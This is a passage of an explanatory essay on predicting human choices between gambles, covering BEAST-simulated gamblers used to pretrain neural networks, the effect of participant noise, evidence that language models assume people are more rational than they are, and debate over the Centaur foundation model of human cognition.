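- treating all outcomes as equally likely
- caring about whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, regardless of its size
- avoiding the gamble that is more likely to cause immediate regret

Suppose someone can take $5 for certain or a gamble with a 60% chance of winning $10 and a 40% chance of losing $1. The gamble has the higher expected value, $5.60. The first three biases all favour the certain $5, and only regret favours the gamble, which pays more than $5 six times in ten. For an agent that imagines only the worst outcomes, the $5 gains an advantage of 6 (5 minus −1), which outweighs the gamble's 0.6 advantage in expected value. If enough agents think this way, most of the population takes the $5. Boltzmann choice based on expected value can't produce that majority at any β of zero or more.

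BEAST simulates 4,000 agents to predict what proportion of people will choose each gamble, as Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) explain in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*. Each agent has its own settings for six properties, including the number of outcomes it imagines and the size of its random error, so the agents are both biased and noisy.

### Training on simulated gamblers first

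The human data came from two public contests, the Choice Prediction Competitions of 2015 and 2018 (CPC15 and CPC18). Entrants predicted what proportion of participants would choose each gamble. Participants chose 25 times in each problem, and after the first five choices they also learned what the other gamble would have paid.

According to *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019), the CPC18 data contain 694,500 decisions by 926 people, but only 270 different problems. Since the contest was about predicting the proportions of choices, thousands of decisions on one problem gave a network only a few training examples.

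Bourgin and colleagues got around this shortage in three steps:

1. They generated about 100,000 new problems like those in CPC15 and 85,000 like those in CPC18, and used BEAST to predict the proportion of people choosing each gamble. The resulting datasets are called synth15 and synth18.
2. They trained a network to reproduce these predictions from the payoffs, probabilities and other details of each problem.
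3. They continued training on the human data with a learning rate 1,000 times smaller, so that the network would adjust what it had learned without losing it.

The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 100 as in the original paper. A prediction that is always 10 percentage points off would score 1.

| Method | CPC15 | CPC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained only on human data | 7.39 | – |
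| BEAST | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Network trained on BEAST's predictions, then on human data | 0.53 | 0.48 |

On CPC15, the typical error fell from about 27 percentage points without the synthetic stage to about 7 with it. The first figure comes from earlier work, so the two networks may also differ in design. The best previous result on CPC15 was 0.70, from a combination of methods that used BEAST's prediction as an input. The lead on CPC18 is less certain because a small test set can give a misleading score. When Bourgin and colleagues drew random sets of 210 problems from a larger collection, BEAST's error varied widely between sets.

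Bourgin and colleagues did not try first training the network on simulated choosers who make random errors but have no biases. The network could also have learned from those choices to weigh payoffs by their probabilities, which is hard to learn from 90 training problems. The fall from 7.39 to 0.53 is good evidence for training on simulated choosers, but it doesn't show how much their biases contributed. Bourgin and colleagues themselves ask whether a simpler theory, such as expected utility, would be enough.

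### How the benefit shrinks

Bourgin and colleagues collected choices13k, a set of 242,879 human judgements on 13,006 problems, to find out whether the synthetic stage still helps when human data are plentiful. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, and about 16 people answered each problem. They then trained networks on increasingly large shares of these problems, with and without first training them on synth15.

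| Share of training problems used | Number of problems | Reduction in error from the synthetic stage (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100 | 2.3 (from 3.9 to 1.6) |
| 25% | about 2,600 | 0.09 |
| 50% | about 5,200 | 0.03 |
| 75% | about 7,800 | 0.02 |
| 100% | about 10,400 | 0.002 (from 0.947 to 0.945) |

With 4% of the human data, the network first trained on synth15 predicted choices better than a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, trained on all of it. With all the human data, the synthetic stage sped up training but barely improved the network's accuracy. Simulated choosers give a network its starting assumptions, as in the training-prior argument, and enough human data can replace those assumptions.

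Theory can also help by limiting what a network can learn. Ho and Griffiths describe a later study of this dataset by Peterson and colleagues, who built networks restricted to the form of classic theories such as prospect theory. With all the data, an unrestricted network outperformed every existing theory, but a model that mixed several classic theories matched its performance with much less data. As Ho and Griffiths write them, these theories put distorted values into the same exponential formula as Boltzmann choice, so they too combine bias with noise.

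### What the theory and the data leave out

If BEAST doesn't reproduce a human error, synth15 doesn't contain it, and the network can learn it only from human data. Theorists revised BEAST between the two competitions, and a network trained on the older version would have started without that improvement. Both synthetic datasets also cover only choices between two gambles, so they include no examples of a hyperbolic discounter giving in to temptation or a chess player making an oversight.

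Human data also have gaps. Thomas and colleagues rebuilt the networks and tested them on people from a different dataset. The CPC15 participants were students in laboratories at two Israeli universities, while the choices13k participants were American online workers.

| Trained on | Error on CPC15 (× 100) | Error on choices13k (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST itself, without a network | 0.98 | 2.53 |
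| synth15, then CPC15 | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| synth15, then choices13k | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| choices13k only | 1.94 | 1.30 |

Each network did much better on the kind of participant it had trained on. The network that was adjusted to the students predicted the online workers slightly worse than unadjusted BEAST did. Even the two networks trained on the larger choices13k dataset predicted the students worse than BEAST did.

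The synthetic stage seems to have helped with unfamiliar participants. It lowered the choices13k network's error on the students from 1.94 to 1.38, although Bourgin and colleagues found almost no benefit on choices13k itself with this much data. Part of the gain may reflect weaker training, because the rebuilt network without the synthetic stage was also less accurate on choices13k than the original.

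### Noise as part of human behaviour

Thomas and colleagues then looked for the kinds of problem on which the two groups differed most. In many of these, one gamble dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as likely to reach any given payoff and more likely to reach some. For example, a 60% chance of $10 dominates a 50% chance of $10. In 95% of such problems in CPC15, people chose the better gamble 84% to 100% of the time. The range in choices13k was 62% to 97%. The online workers' choices were also closer to an even split when the gambles' expected values were far apart.

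Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers were making noisier choices. They took the network adjusted to the students and changed each of its predictions p to

new prediction = g × 0.5 + (1 − g) × L(f × ln(p / (1 − p)))

where g is the share of participants who guess, f weakens the preferences of the rest, and L converts log-odds back into a probability. The values that best fitted choices13k were g = 0.276 and f = 0.62.

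The guessing has the same effect on the average choice rate as epsilon-random action with ε = 0.276. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.62 is the same as multiplying a Boltzmann chooser's β by 0.62. If the network predicts that 95% of students will choose gamble A, the formula predicts 76% for online workers, and a prediction of 30% becomes 41%. The noise weakens a preference but never reverses it, so the network still has to predict correctly which gamble people prefer.

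This change reduced the error on choices13k from 2.77 to 1.53, closing more than half of the gap to the networks trained on that dataset. It also raised the error on CPC15 from 0.53 to 1.43, as expected if the students were less noisy. The formula leaves some of the difference unexplained. For example, it can't predict a share above 86%, although higher shares occur in choices13k. Chance variation among the roughly 16 people per problem could explain some of those higher shares.

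It is unclear why the online workers were noisier. They may have been careless, but Thomas and colleagues cite studies in which laboratory participants often failed to follow instructions, including one in which online workers did better. Pay may also have contributed. The students received the full result of one randomly chosen decision, while the online workers received a tenth of it, and a loss meant no bonus. A worker choosing between two gambles that could only lose had no money at stake, so some of the apparent random error may have been reasonable indifference.

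The data contain only the proportion of people choosing each gamble, so we can't tell whether about a quarter of the workers always guessed or everyone guessed about a quarter of the time. An assistant would need to know which, because it can't infer what people want from their choices if they always guess.

A simulator of these online workers needs both bias and noise. With noise alone, it would often be wrong about which gamble is more popular, and it would exaggerate the size of the majority if it had only the students' biases. Researchers may have to re-estimate the amount of noise for each new group of people or payment scheme.

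Heavy noise can also hide a bias. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system in which language models propose theories of choice, design experiments and revise the theories. To test it, the researchers simulated people who compared two products using expert ratings and a known strategy, then replaced some of the choices with coin tosses. A language model rated from 0 to 1 how closely each recovered theory matched the true strategy. The average was 0.70 without noise, 0.60 when half the choices were coin tosses and 0.53 when three-quarters were. As the noise increased, the recovered theories relied more on lapses of attention to explain the choices, until some described the choices as purely random.

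### Language models expect people to be rational

A large language model might learn how people err from the enormous amount of human writing it trains on, without simulated choosers. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 9,831 of the choices13k problems. The models had to predict one person's choice, predict the proportion of people choosing each gamble, or make the choice themselves. In some trials they answered at once, and in others they reasoned step by step first.

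The table shows results for predicting one person's choice after step-by-step reasoning. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | – | 0.48 |

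GPT-4o almost always predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value. The error figures reported with these correlations imply that most people preferred the gamble with the lower expected value in about 26% of the problems, but GPT-4o predicted that choice in only 3%. Random error around expected value would produce such a majority only by chance, when people are almost evenly split.

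Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' answers were less rational but generally no closer to people's. GPT-4o's correlation fell to 0.28 with expected value and to 0.48 with people's choices. GPT-4-Turbo's answers looked most like a mixture in which most were nearly rational but some ignored the probabilities.

The prompts may have exaggerated the result because they described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

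Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, inferring what someone likes from what they choose. In an earlier experiment, people had ranked 47 choices by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. Choosing one sweet over two others, for instance, suggests a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's, and people's ranking correlated at 0.98 with models that assume Boltzmann choice. The language models seem to have learned how people expect others to choose, which differs from how people actually choose. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may contribute, because it removes mistakes from much of the text the models train on.

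The five models date from 2024. A study of newer models, described in The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, used a collection of experiments with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. The researchers compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families, which have learned only to continue text, with versions further trained as assistants. The base model predicted human behavior better in nearly every comparison. Reasoning models lost the most accuracy, and the gap widened from Qwen2 to Qwen3.5.

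The researchers think that training a model to be helpful pushes it towards correct answers and away from typical human ones. They also checked whether assistants did worse only because their answers vary less than people's, and found this unlikely to be the whole explanation. The study covers hundreds of experiments, so it doesn't measure how closely newer models follow expected value in gambles. But it suggests further training as an assistant still makes a model worse at predicting people.

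### Networks trained directly on human choices

An ambitious alternative to simulated choosers is a language model trained on human choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) transcribed 160 psychological experiments into plain language, covering more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They used this collection, Psych-101, to adapt Llama 3.1 70B into a model called Centaur, adding only 0.15% to the original number of parameters.

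The table gives the average loss for predicting people's responses, measured in the same way as for the ToMnet. The specialised models are psychologists' models for particular tasks, including one based on prospect theory.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
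| Choices among three options, where similar training tasks had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to giving a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for a loss of 0.58. In familiar experiments, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised model in every case but one. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for simple two-player games, in which a network trained on more than 90,000 human decisions predicted people's choices better than the leading theories.

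Researchers at Zhejiang University argue that Centaur may have memorised patterns in its training data without understanding the tasks. SciTechDaily's *Did Scientists Overestimate AI’s Ability To Think Like Humans?* describes one of their tests, which replaced the description of a task with the instruction to choose option A. Centaur kept giving the answers that had been correct in the original experiment.

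This is a weakness in a simulated person, because a human participant would choose A as instructed. It matters less for predicting people in ordinary experiments, which rarely consist of such an instruction. Centaur's training data probably included few examples of people obeying one.

Binz and colleagues had already published some evidence that Centaur does more than repeat familiar patterns. Besides testing it on new tasks, they had it complete whole experiments using its own earlier answers instead of a real person's. In a task about choosing between two uncertain sources of reward, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In another task, its simulated participants differed in how they learned, much as real ones do, whereas the human proxy in Overcooked tends to copy an average person. These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't rule out shortcuts that happen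 to work across many experiments.

Critics have also noted that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person can. A network that copies human choices does not necessarily acquire the limits behind them. Simmons and colleagues built such limits into their simulated partners from the start.

Researchers also dispute whether Centaur explains anything. Pirolli, Ritter and Stocco (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They add that its developers originally presented it as the first unified model of human cognition, but toned down this claim in the final published paper. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's answers can't show that a system produces them the way people do.

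An assistant can correctly predict that someone will turn down a good gamble without identifying which error caused the choice. The habit model in Overcooked has the same drawback. A BEAST agent at least has a separate setting for each bias, so a designer can change one and see how that affects the choice.
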